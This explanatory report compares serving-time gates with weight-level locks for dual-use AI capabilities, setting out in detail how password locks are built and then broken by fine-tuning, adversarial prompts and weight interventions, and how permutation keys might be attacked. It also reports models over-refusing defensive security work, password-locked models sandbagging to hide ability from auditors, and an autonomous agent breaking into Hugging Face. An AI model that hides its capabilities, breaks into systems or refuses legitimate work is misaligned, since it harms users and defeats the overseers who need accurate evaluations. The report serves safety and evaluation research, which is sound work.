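# Weight-level locks and deployment-level access control for dual-use AI capabilities

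## What is the difference between locking a capability in the weights and gating it at serving time?

Access control for dual-use AI capabilities means giving trusted users of an AI model a capability that the developer withholds from everyone else. A capability is dual-use when it can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, skill at finding software flaws helps both engineers who fix them and intruders who exploit them, and knowledge of virology can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon.

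A weight-level lock is built into the model, so the capability appears only with a key or with an added set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A serving-time gate is part of the service around the model, where software and staff decide which accounts, requests and answers to allow. The difference matters most when somebody copies the model, because the copy includes the lock but not the gate.

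The large commercial programmes of 2026 rely on gates. For example, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding a cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Locks are still a research subject. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested their lock on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters (learned numbers), far smaller than commercial models.

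### The dual-use dilemma

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunology student or a vaccine designer might ask this, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system and has split that plainly harmful request into a series of harmless-looking technical ones (a decomposition attack). Because the question is the same in each case, a developer who decides by content alone must give all these people the same reply. The dual-use dilemma is that any rule based on content alone will turn away some honest users and let some dishonest ones through.

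The same problem is sharper in cybersecurity because defenders routinely use attackers' tools. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for a standard list of common weaknesses, which could be a routine check or the first step of a break-in.

Models sometimes refuse legitimate security work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and uselessly vague answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 43.8% of requests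 for help with hardening a system, a clearly defensive task. Newer models may well do better, but the problem persisted in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines.

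Asking users for their reasons does not help much, since anyone can type a reason. In the competition data, prompts that mentioned authorisation ("I'm on the blue team") were refused more often than the others, 21.8% against 11.6%. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote those prompts without the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had come to associate such claims with attempts at manipulation. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request and then complied with another that asked for identical actions after a different preamble.

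Both Wybitul and Linder's group conclude that a user's stated purpose is poor evidence, but they propose different replacements. Linder and colleagues would judge the technical substance more carefully. They would weigh how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow and how much expertise the answer supplies against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. That should produce a better line, but the same line would still apply to everyone, and they concede that an attacker can cross it in small steps. Wybitul wants evidence from outside the conversation, such as a confirmed affiliation with a laboratory. The two approaches are compatible, because a provider could judge content to decide which requests need a credential and then answer those requests only for users who have one.

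### Weights, training and the path of a request

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a much smaller set of examples and needs far less computing. Anyone who has the weights can therefore change what the model does without paying for pre-training again.

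What most people use is a system with a model somewhere in the middle. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. In a typical hosted service a request takes the following path:

1. The user signs in, and the account carries an access tier, a level of permission that depends on how thoroughly the company has checked its owner.
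2. A safeguard classifier, which may be a separate small model, scores the request and blocks or reroutes it if it looks dangerous.
3. The model computes an answer. Its own training may lead it to refuse.
4. Another classifier checks the answer before the user sees it, or while the model is still writing.
5. The service keeps a log, which lets staff or software notice a pattern across many requests and close an account.

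The order of these steps varies by company, and some may be missing. Some business customers use services that retain no data, and others reach a model through a third party's platform, where the developer knows less about who is asking and why. OpenAI warned that it may limit its more permissive cyber models in such settings.

### Where each barrier sits

A password lock is triggered by text in the request, but the model's response to that text is trained into its weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by fine-tuning on both ordinary prompts paired with a weak model's answers, and prompts containing a password paired with a strong model's answers. The resulting model performs well when given the password, which an outsider lacks, and imitates the weak model otherwise. The group built these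 models to test methods of drawing out hidden abilities, not as a product.

With a permutation key, the authorised user changes the model before running it. The key used by El Feghali and colleagues lists which components in different layers to swap, covering about 5% of the parameters. Swapping them moves the weights without changing their values, but it changes what the network computes, and the developer trains the restricted capability into the rearranged network. An outsider can have all the weights without having the key, which takes up about 13 kilobytes for the 650-million-parameter model, and no prompt can replace it.

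A removable module is a small set of extra weights that holds one category of knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity and other subjects, and could switch each one off. If the developer deletes a module from the public copy, outsiders don't have its weights and can't recover them by guessing a hidden arrangement.

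Safeguard classifiers are fundamentally different because no secret unlocks the capability. The model behind the classifier has the full capability and will use it for any request that gets through, unless its own training makes it refuse. An outsider needs only a wording that passes the classifier, or control of the machine that runs it.

An access tier limits a capability to approved accounts. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for one vetted-user programme, asks for identification and details of professional use, and states that these measures will not stop all misuse. Approval can change which set of weights answers a user's requests, as well as which filters apply. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's cyber partners had complained of refusals from earlier models; users in the highest tier now get GPT-5.4-Cyber,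 a version fine-tuned to refuse less. Selecting weights by tier is still a serving-time gate, because the permissive weights contain no lock and anyone who copied them could use them freely.

### Never learned, suppressed or removable

"The model can't do that" may describe several different situations. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would bring those answers out. A reasonable prompt can't itself supply the skill, so it may ask the model to act as a professional translator but may not include a dictionary. If such a prompt exists but an auditor doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that auditor. Their definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out, which are the ones that concern a developer whose weights may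 leak.

Developers can keep a model from learning a capability by leaving the relevant text out of its training data, a method called data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models protected by the best methods applied after training, in attacks of up to 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Fine-tuning can still teach a filtered model the missing material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on some 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. When they also trained the model against medical text at intervals during pre-training, reaching that level took about 2.1 million tokens. These figures are useful for comparing methods, but they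 are weak evidence of how soon a real attacker would succeed, because predicting the next word of a medical paper is very different from doing laboratory work.

Suppression leaves the knowledge in the network and changes the model's output. Refusal training and password locks work this way, as does "unlearning" in many cases, a family of methods meant to erase a subject from a finished model. A small amount of fine-tuning can undo the suppression without teaching the model the subject again. In password-locked models, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the performance on tasks requiring long written answers.

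A model can fully learn a subject while confining that knowledge to a removable module. It can use the knowledge while the module is in place, and deleting the module should leave a model that resembles one never trained on the text that taught it. How close the resemblance is depends on how separable the subject is from the model's other knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language account of the module research, says that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic has not used the technique in any of its Claude models.

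A permutation key fits none of these descriptions neatly. As with suppression, the public file contains the knowledge, but the public arrangement of the weights does not use it.

### Four adversaries

Whether a barrier holds depends on who is pushing against it. The table sets out four adversaries by what they start with.

| Adversary | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user | An ordinary account and unlimited freedom of wording | Higher access tier, keys, weights |
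| User with a stolen or lent credential | Someone else's approved account, password or key | Weights, unless the developer has published them |
| Thief or downloader | The weights, and a machine with no filters or logs | Keys, and any module stored elsewhere |
| Insider | Weights and keys | Only what internal controls keep out of reach |

Thieves and downloaders share a row because both can run and retrain the model in private, but they may have different files. A downloader gets what the developer published, which may have had a module removed. A thief who reaches the company's servers may find that module stored with the model, or find the key in the memory of the machine that uses it. Open-weight release lets anyone download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

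People can also move from one row to another. The agent that attacked Hugging Face submitted a malicious dataset, used it to run code on a processing machine, and from there collected credentials for the company's cloud systems.

When an attacker has the weights, the amount of fine-tuning they can do matters as much as the model they start with. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text and called this a limited adversary. They expect that an attacker with much more text could partly recover the capability, even from a model trained on filtered data. A claim that a lock "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little unless the reader knows how much fine-tuning the researchers tried.

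### Four tests

Leakage is the amount of the capability that reaches someone without permission, whether through clever prompts, fine-tuning or error. It is hard to measure because an attacker who fine-tunes a model may be teaching it new material rather than releasing what was already there. To tell the two apart, El Feghali and colleagues hid 400 invented biographies behind their key, fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of them and asked for the other half. They ran the same attack on a model that had never seen any of the biographies, so that only an advantage over that model would count as a leak.

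A good weight-level lock makes outside audits difficult because it hides the capability from inspectors without a key as well as from users. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the possibility that developers could conceal capabilities from auditors to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. An inspector of a serving-time gate can send test requests and count refusals, but needs the company's cooperation to see who has which level of access and what the logs contain.

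Key management means issuing, storing, revoking and replacing whatever grants access. Online services have long experience with this. After the July intrusion, for example, Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and issued new ones. A permutation key is harder to replace because the developer fixes it before pre-training begins, and the old key will keep working on every copy of the weights already in circulation. El Feghali and colleagues list careful key management among the things a real deployment would still need.

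The last test is whether the control still works after someone steals the weights. Classifiers, tiers and logs all run on the developer's machines, so they don't constrain a thief who runs the model elsewhere. A weight-level lock may still constrain the thief, depending on whether the thief also took the key or the module and on how much fine-tuning the thief can do.

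## Does a password in the prompt keep a capability hidden?

A password lock can hide a capability from people who type ordinary requests, but it is weak against people who can fine-tune the model. Since 2024, researchers have often restored a locked capability without the password, using only a few good examples.

Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described the idea in the post *Password-locked models*, online by August 2023. He wanted to know whether capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, still work on a model that underperforms, and how well a company could hide its models' abilities from regulators. Roger predicted that fine-tuning on good answers would reveal a locked ability very quickly. He expected reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts, to be less effective. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested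 both methods on larger models in 2024.

### How the lock is made

The group's coding experiment went as follows:

1. They fine-tuned Deepseek-7B-Coder, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, on answers written by GPT-4. This gave them a strong model.
2. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong one. It attempted the problems but did them badly.
3. They paired the weak model's answers with plain prompts, and the strong model's answers with prompts that had the password at the beginning and the end.
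4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder on the two sets together.

If x is a problem and p is the password, the training data consist of pairs (x, weak answer) and (p + x + p, strong answer). The trained model uses the same weights to give weak answers without the password and strong answers with it.

Imitating a real weak model also hides the lock, because the model's mistakes look like a lack of ability. A refusal can lead users to suspect that the model may be withholding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found locked models harder to detect when they had learned to copy an actual weaker model than when they had learned from instructions to underperform. A developer who only wants to control access doesn't need to hide the lock and can train the model to refuse.

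### How much training removes it

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks. They reserved 30% of each task's problems for unlocking attempts and 20% for measuring the result, and they never used the password while trying to unlock a model.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Problems | Good demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 | Often one, for most of the performance |
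| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 | Often one, for most of the performance |
| Explaining faults in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 | Few, but performance stayed below the level with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions (the MMLU test) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 | A few hundred |

Multiple-choice questions probably took more examples because a single-letter answer is easy to memorise and carries little information, whereas a worked solution shows the model a whole way of responding. The gap in the fault-finding task arose because the strong model had been trained with reinforcement learning and was better than the reference answers used as demonstrations. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own answers recovered very nearly full performance on every task.

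The quality of the demonstrations therefore matters more than their number. When the locked models were trained on answers from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, they outperformed it but often remained far below their real ability, however many answers the training included. This gives a developer some protection against an attacker who has no good examples of a dangerous skill.

However, the examples need not cover the dangerous skill itself. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one branch of the subject, or from one level of difficulty, unlocked the rest. A model locked on both coding and mathematics recovered both after fine-tuning on either. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject. Giving each subject its own password did not stop fine-tuning on one from unlocking others, and it made the lock worse, because the models did better without the password and less well with it. Fine-tuning on a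 subject that had never been locked had little effect. An attacker therefore needs good examples of some locked skill, and a developer who locks harmless subjects along with dangerous ones may make those examples easier to find.

Greenblatt's group also tried to unlock models without demonstrations. The locked model wrote answers, a checker marked them right or wrong, and they trained the model further to favour the right ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and fault-finding. It worked less well in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B solves so few problems that there are few right answers to reward. It did not work on a model locked to produce random text.

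Roger had seen the same obstacle in a smaller test. He trained models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters to add up to ten one-digit numbers, but leave out the seventh and later numbers unless the password was present. Reinforcement learning barely improved accuracy without the password in any of the four models, although Roger thought more training and expertise might have solved the task. In the 2024 experiments, though, models first trained on middling demonstrations often reached a high score in fewer steps than models that learned from rewards alone.

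All these models were locked late in training, during fine-tuning, and other research suggests that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes. To test whether an earlier lock would be harder to remove, the group trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply chains of simple functions to short lists of digits. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others trained on locked data from the beginning. The models locked from the beginning took two to four times as much data to unlock as the others, but a small number of examples was still enough.

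### Later attempts to unlock and to strengthen the lock

The finding about single demonstrations also held for a model ten times larger. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, fine-tuned locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found that one correct answer to a question from the locked test was enough to restore full performance. Fine-tuning on tests where the models already performed at full strength did not unlock them, which agrees with the 2024 result for subjects that had never been locked. Training the models not to refuse also failed, because they were giving wrong answers rather than refusing.

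In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tried to strengthen the password lock by combining it with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal activity on chosen material so that the model cannot produce a useful answer. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) compared four earlier password schemes and found that only Hofstätter's group had tested theirs against adversarial prompts, which are written to get around a restriction. According to *Locket*, the scheme resists such prompts but damages abilities that the developer meant to leave open.

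A re-test in November 2026 had less favourable results. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the hidden ability without the password from the two kinds of locked model in *The Elicitation Game*. They used two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

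| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruction-trained | With circuit breaking, base | With circuit breaking, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Opening words of the answer supplied | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
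| Retraining selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Niyigaba and colleagues judged that retraining a few chosen attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words, recovered most of the hidden ability in ordinary password-locked models. Simple prompting did about as well on these models without access to the weights. Circuit breaking helped the instruction-trained model, where prompting scored roughly what guessing would on four-option questions. It didn't reliably protect the base model, which scored 61% when the researchers supplied the first words of its answer.

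Ordinary fine-tuning did surprisingly badly against the plain password lock, probably because the researchers used few demonstrations on multiple-choice tests, for which Greenblatt's group had needed hundreds. The results also varied widely between runs. A failed fine-tuning attempt is therefore poor evidence that a lock is strong, because another attacker may have more examples or a better method.

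Adding random noise has also had mixed results. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that small random changes to the weights raised the scores of two password-locked models, but never when the password was present. The noise seemed to disrupt the lock more than the capability. In the 2026 re-test, noise recovered little of the hidden capability in models with plain password locks and almost none in the circuit-broken models.

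### Passwords as real access control

In *Secure Your Model* (2024), Tang, Chuang and colleagues tried to turn the same mechanism into a product by proposing a "key prompt" that would reserve a model's useful answers for authorised users. According to He and colleagues, Tang's group did not test adversarial prompts, and their work, like Greenblatt's, showed that a person with the weights can reactivate a locked feature by fine-tuning.

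*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to knowledge that some professions need but the public may not. The key is a string of ten random tokens that an authorised user puts in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. For each restricted question, the training data contained both a detailed answer and a refusal. The model was trained to prefer the answer when the key was present and the refusal when it was absent, and to answer unrestricted questions with or without the key.

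They tested this on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one experiment, the restricted subject was medicine, represented by about 7,300 exchanges from an online forum where patients ask doctors questions. The models chose correctly between answering and refusing in at least 99.7% of the test cases. In the other, the models first learned facts about 200 invented authors, and the key then protected the facts about a tenth of them. Here the models chose correctly 95% to 98% of the time, but a model that answered everything would have scored 91%, because most of the test questions were unrestricted. The lock did little harm to general ability. The MMLU score of the newest of the three models fell from 65.2% to 63.9%.

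To test robustness, Liu and colleagues tried random keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length, and the models refused every time. This result was almost certain, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 ten-token keys, far too many to guess. Random keys would also rarely resemble the real one, so the test shows little about what happens when someone has nine of the ten tokens right. Liu and colleagues didn't report trying adversarial prompts or fine-tuning, the two methods that had worked or would soon work against other password locks. They acknowledged that the system has one fixed key and only two levels of access, which would make it awkward for an organisation whose staff need different permissions.

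### Why fine-tuning doesn't need the password

All these schemes share a weakness because the password is only part of the input. It changes the activity inside the network, which leads to the strong answer instead of the weak one. The same weights produce both answers, and nothing in them is encrypted. As Greenblatt and colleagues observe, the model may have learned little more than to do the task properly when the password is present.

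An attacker can remove the need for a password by fine-tuning the model on good answers to prompts without one, until it gives such answers by default. The model already has the capability, so only a small adjustment to the weights is needed, which would explain why one demonstration can be enough. Separate passwords for separate subjects may have given so little protection because the locks all rely on the same general mechanism for withholding good answers, and weakening it for one subject would tend to weaken it for others.

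A longer password doesn't help, because the attacker never has to find it. A developer could instead try to make the locked behaviour harder to change, as Hofstätter's group did with circuit breaking, or have the key alter the network itself, as El Feghali and colleagues did with their permutation key.

### Users who cannot fine-tune

Most customers of a hosted model have no access to its weights, so they cannot use the most effective attacks unless the company fine-tunes the locked model on customers' data, a service that some providers sell. For customers who can only send prompts, the lock's strength depends on how well it resists attacks made through prompts.

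He and colleagues measured that resistance on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they had trained to refuse mathematics, database queries, summaries or general-knowledge questions unless the password was present. Simple tricks, such as claiming an emergency, did not work, but automated attacks that search for an effective prompt often did. The most successful of these got past the refusal in 68% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model and subject.

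Those figures are probably higher than an ordinary outsider would achieve. The researchers assumed that the attacker could practise on a private copy of the locked model, and they counted any response without words such as "sorry" or "unable" as a success, even if it was wrong. They were also comparing password locks with their own alternative. But Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that they made no special effort to protect their models against adversarial prompts, and the 2026 re-test recovered a good deal of the hidden capability using only solved examples. A password lock that only teaches a model to underperform or refuse cannot be relied on to stop a persistent user.

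Password locks can also fail when one model has several locked subjects. When He and colleagues locked both mathematics and database queries in one model, it still solved 35% of the mathematics problems without the password, compared with 40% before locking. Training the model to refuse one subject had apparently undone most of its training to refuse the other.

A company that runs the model on its own machines may not need a password inside the model. In the comments on *Password-locked models*, a reader asked what such a model could do that a good model, a bad model and a few lines of password-checking code could not. Someone replied that an inspector with the code would see the software check but could not tell that a model was password-locked. This helps someone who wants to conceal a capability, but it is of little use to a company that openly sells or grants access.

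There are practical arguments for keeping the control inside one model. Liu and colleagues point out that separate versions for different groups of users are expensive to train and maintain. They also argue that an outside filter may block an entire answer because part of it is restricted, even when the model could have answered from public knowledge alone. According to He and colleagues, the number of versions also grows quickly, so a company selling ten features in any combination would need 1,023 models.

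Their own system, Locket, uses one model and has no password for customers to pass on. The service looks up what a customer's account allows and attaches small sets of weights that make the model refuse everything else. The automated attacks succeeded against it at most 5% of the time. But the service adds the refusals to an otherwise unrestricted model, so anyone who copied the underlying weights could run them without the lock.

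## Does a key that changes the weights hold better?

A key that rearranges the weights avoids one weakness of a password, because nothing a user types can put the model into its restricted arrangement. In small-scale tests, attackers without the key recovered nothing. But those tests used memorised facts, and it is unclear whether the key would protect a general skill equally well.

El Feghali and colleagues designed the Tiered Language Model to let developers publish every weight of a model and still reserve some abilities for authorised users.

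### One set of weights, two arrangements

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information between words, and a larger group of neurons then processes each word separately. The layers have the same shape, so a head or neuron can be moved from one layer into another, although it receives different inputs there.

The key is a list of swaps, each between two attention heads or two neurons in different layers. Swapping two heads exchanges the weights that determine what each head attends to, what information it passes on and how its output re-enters the network. Swapping two neurons exchanges their incoming and outgoing weights. The swaps cover about 5% of the model's parameters.

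The downloaded file is the public configuration. An authorised user applies the exchanges to get the keyed configuration. On one Nvidia H100 chip, applying them took under 4 milliseconds for models of up to 1 billion parameters and about 41 milliseconds for a model of 30 billion.

A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali's group randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, the model's score on the MMLU test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model had learned to work with each parameter in its original place, so a developer has to train both the original and the swapped arrangement from the start.

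### How the two arrangements learn different things

Let S be the swappable weights and R the rest. E(arrangement, text) is an arrangement's average error in predicting the next token of a text. The training algorithm uses the gradient of that error with respect to S, written ∇S E, to determine how to change each weight in S to reduce the error.

In the first stage, both arrangements learn from the same ordinary text, under two rules:

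gradient for S = ∇S E(keyed, ordinary text)

gradient for R = ½ ∇R E(public, ordinary text) + ½ ∇R E(keyed, ordinary text)

The first rule trains the swappable weights, S, only on the keyed arrangement's errors. The second trains the remaining weights, R, equally on the errors of both arrangements. The public arrangement also contains S, but its errors don't change S, so training makes it rely on R. Later changes to S should then harm the public arrangement less.

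The second stage adds the restricted ability. The developer freezes R and changes only S, to make this sum as small as possible:

E(keyed, private text) + β · KL(before ‖ after)

The first term trains the keyed arrangement on the private material. The second is a penalty for changing the public arrangement, which El Feghali and colleagues measured on ordinary text. "Before" and "after" are the probabilities that the public arrangement gives to each possible next token w, before this stage and now. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart they are:

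KL(before ‖ after) = Σ before(w) · log(before(w) / after(w))

The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The group set its weight, β, to 0.1. With smaller values, the keyed arrangement learned the private text better, but the public behaviour drifted further.

### What the key unlocked

El Feghali and colleagues trained a 180-million-parameter model on 18 billion tokens of English web text and a 650-million-parameter model on 65 billion tokens. They then put three kinds of material behind keys.

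The larger model learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens. The keyed arrangement's errors on Spanish fell steadily and its English stayed stable, while the public arrangement got no better at Spanish. The keyed arrangement's Spanish ability was still modest. When prompted in Spanish to complete "The capital of Spain is", it wrote in good Spanish that the capital was one of the cities of the province of Madrid, while the public arrangement repeated fragments of the prompt.

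A model of the same size also learned to follow instructions by training on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. The keyed arrangement's win rate, as judged by another language model, rose from about 50% to more than 85% within 500 training steps, and the public arrangement's fell to about 15%.

For the third test, the smaller model memorised the ages, professions, hobbies and salaries of 400 invented people. It recalled them perfectly with the key and recalled none without it.

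These tasks were stand-ins for advanced cyber and virology work, which models this small can't do. Still, the results show that the training can separate a language, a way of responding and a set of facts from the public arrangement.

The method also works with several keys. The group gave a 180-million-parameter model three keys, each covering a different 5% of the parameters, and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. A user at the second level applies the first two keys and gets both German and Turkish. The model kept its earlier languages as it learned later ones, and its public English error varied by less than 0.005. For comparison, the English errors of the 180-million- and 650-million-parameter models differed by about 0.34.

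### What it costs

Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation. The group found that training the keyed arrangement at only one step in 20 adds about 5%, with little loss of quality. The public arrangement of the smaller model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error, so matching an ordinary model would take about 11% more computation in all.

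One alternative is to publish an ordinary model and give authorised users a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. An adapter with 1% of the model's parameter count learned Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement did. The key is far smaller than the adapter because it contains only positions.

| Model size (parameters) | 1% adapter | 5% permutation key | Adapter size divided by key size |
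|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB | 560 |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB | 859 |
| 1 billion | 16 MiB | 16.70 KiB | 995 |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB | 7,378 |
| 200 billion | 3.7 GiB | 539.06 KiB | 7,140 |

The key sizes are calculations of how small a key could be under ideal compression, and the group's own key files are larger. If a model has N interchangeable units and the key makes k swaps, the number of possible keys is

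N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2^k · k!)

This counts the ways to choose 2k units and then sort them into pairs. The base-2 logarithm of that count is the number of bits needed to identify one key. The group calculated the bits separately for heads and neurons, then added them. For the smallest model the total is about 48,000 bits, which means there are roughly 2^48,000 possible keys, too many for anyone to try them all.

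The adapter has the advantage that, like a removable module, it can be left out of the public file, so outsiders have no hidden arrangement to find. El Feghali and colleagues prefer to publish everything, partly because outside researchers can't study withheld weights.

### Three attacks

El Feghali and colleagues tried to recover the 400 biographies in three ways.

The first was to fine-tune the public arrangement on half of the biographies and ask for the other half. In each question, the group gave three facts about a person and asked for the fourth. For comparison, it did the same with an ordinary model and with a tiered model that had not yet learned any biographies. All three models soon memorised the facts about the 200 people used for fine-tuning, but none recalled anything about the others, even after 100 passes through the data.

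In the second attack, the attacker knew part of the key. The group applied random portions of it, from 5% upwards, and averaged the results of 100 draws at each size. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply.

The third attack looked for the swappable units in the published weights. After private fine-tuning, the neurons in the key tended to have smaller weights than the others. The attacker was told how many units the key contained and picked that many with the smallest weights. In the best case, about 54% of the picks were correct. This is also the F1 score, because the number of picks equaled the number of units in the key.

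Knowing which units belong to the key doesn't reveal how they pair up. Ten units can be paired in 945 ways and 20 units in about 650 million, and a real key contains far more units. The size difference still helps an attacker narrow the search. This clue was weaker in the model with three keys, where the best combined attack scored about 41%, possibly because the group put a small extra penalty on the keyed weights in the two-tier models but not in that one. If so, developers could weaken the clue by changing the training.

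### Is the comparison with password locks fair?

El Feghali and colleagues contrast the first attack with the results for password-locked models, where a modest amount of private data was enough to break the lock. The two experiments tested different things. Greenblatt and colleagues locked general skills such as coding and mathematics, where a worked solution to one problem shows the model a way of answering the rest. El Feghali's group used biographies, assigning the professions, hobbies and salaries at random and never using one twice, so memorising half of the biographies would not teach any model the other half.

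The first attack could therefore succeed only by recovering stored facts. Its failure is evidence that fine-tuning the public arrangement doesn't simply disable the lock, as it can with a password. But a fair comparison would put the same material behind both kinds of lock. The group could have hidden the biographies behind a password and run the same attack, or tried to recover a general skill locked with the permutation key.

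Testing a general skill needs a different measure, because fine-tuning can teach the skill to a model that never had it. The test should measure whether the locked model learns it from less training text. Researchers could fine-tune two public arrangements on increasing amounts of Spanish, one from a model with Spanish behind its key and one from the same model before it learned Spanish. If both needed the same amount of text to reach a given level, the hidden Spanish would have given an attacker no advantage. If the locked model needed only a tenth as much, an attacker could use the published file to avoid most of the training.

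Either result is plausible. The public arrangement has never used the Spanish-trained parts in their proper order, so it has no working Spanish ability for fine-tuning to reactivate. But each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights when it moves, and some neurons might still be useful in the wrong layer. Fine-tuning might also adapt them to a new use without reconstructing the key.

The instruction-following model would be a poor test subject on its own, because ordinary models can learn to follow instructions quickly. A fast recovery might show only that the skill takes little training to learn. Any comparison with passwords should also account for when the lock was added. Greenblatt's group found that a lock is harder to remove when training includes it from the beginning, as it does in tiered models, so early training could explain some of the tiered models' resistance.

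### Searching for a working arrangement

The enormous number of keys protects against blind guessing, but an attacker could use feedback to guide the search. The keyed arrangement can write both English and Spanish, so an attacker could test a candidate key on any English text, without private data. The search would still be difficult, because the public arrangement also writes good English, and mixtures of the two arrangements may write badly and give few hints about the key. The partial-key experiment doesn't settle how difficult, because it measured only recall of the biographies, and prediction error might fall gradually while recall is still near zero.

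An attacker may not need the original key, either. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) uses secret permutations to hide one image classifier inside another. It proves that deciding whether a network has any permutation that performs a given task is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though some individual networks may still be easy.

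Guo and colleagues also found useful permutations in a network where nobody had hidden anything. They took a network trained only on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, and rearranged its weights to resemble those of a second network trained on CIFAR-10, a different set with ten categories. The rearranged network classified 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.35% for a network trained normally on CIFAR-10. This isn't a practical attack, because they needed a trained CIFAR-10 network to guide the matching. They could also move individual weights, while a Tiered Language Model moves whole heads and neurons, which allows far fewer arrangements.

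Some researchers have tested permutation locks against attackers who search for the key. In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a lock for finished language models. Its key stays inside a tamper-proof part of the chip. The lock shuffles signals between neurons in one layer, and the developer adjusts the surrounding weights so that only the right key cancels the shuffle. Without the key the whole model is useless, so developers can't use this lock to release a safe version to the public.

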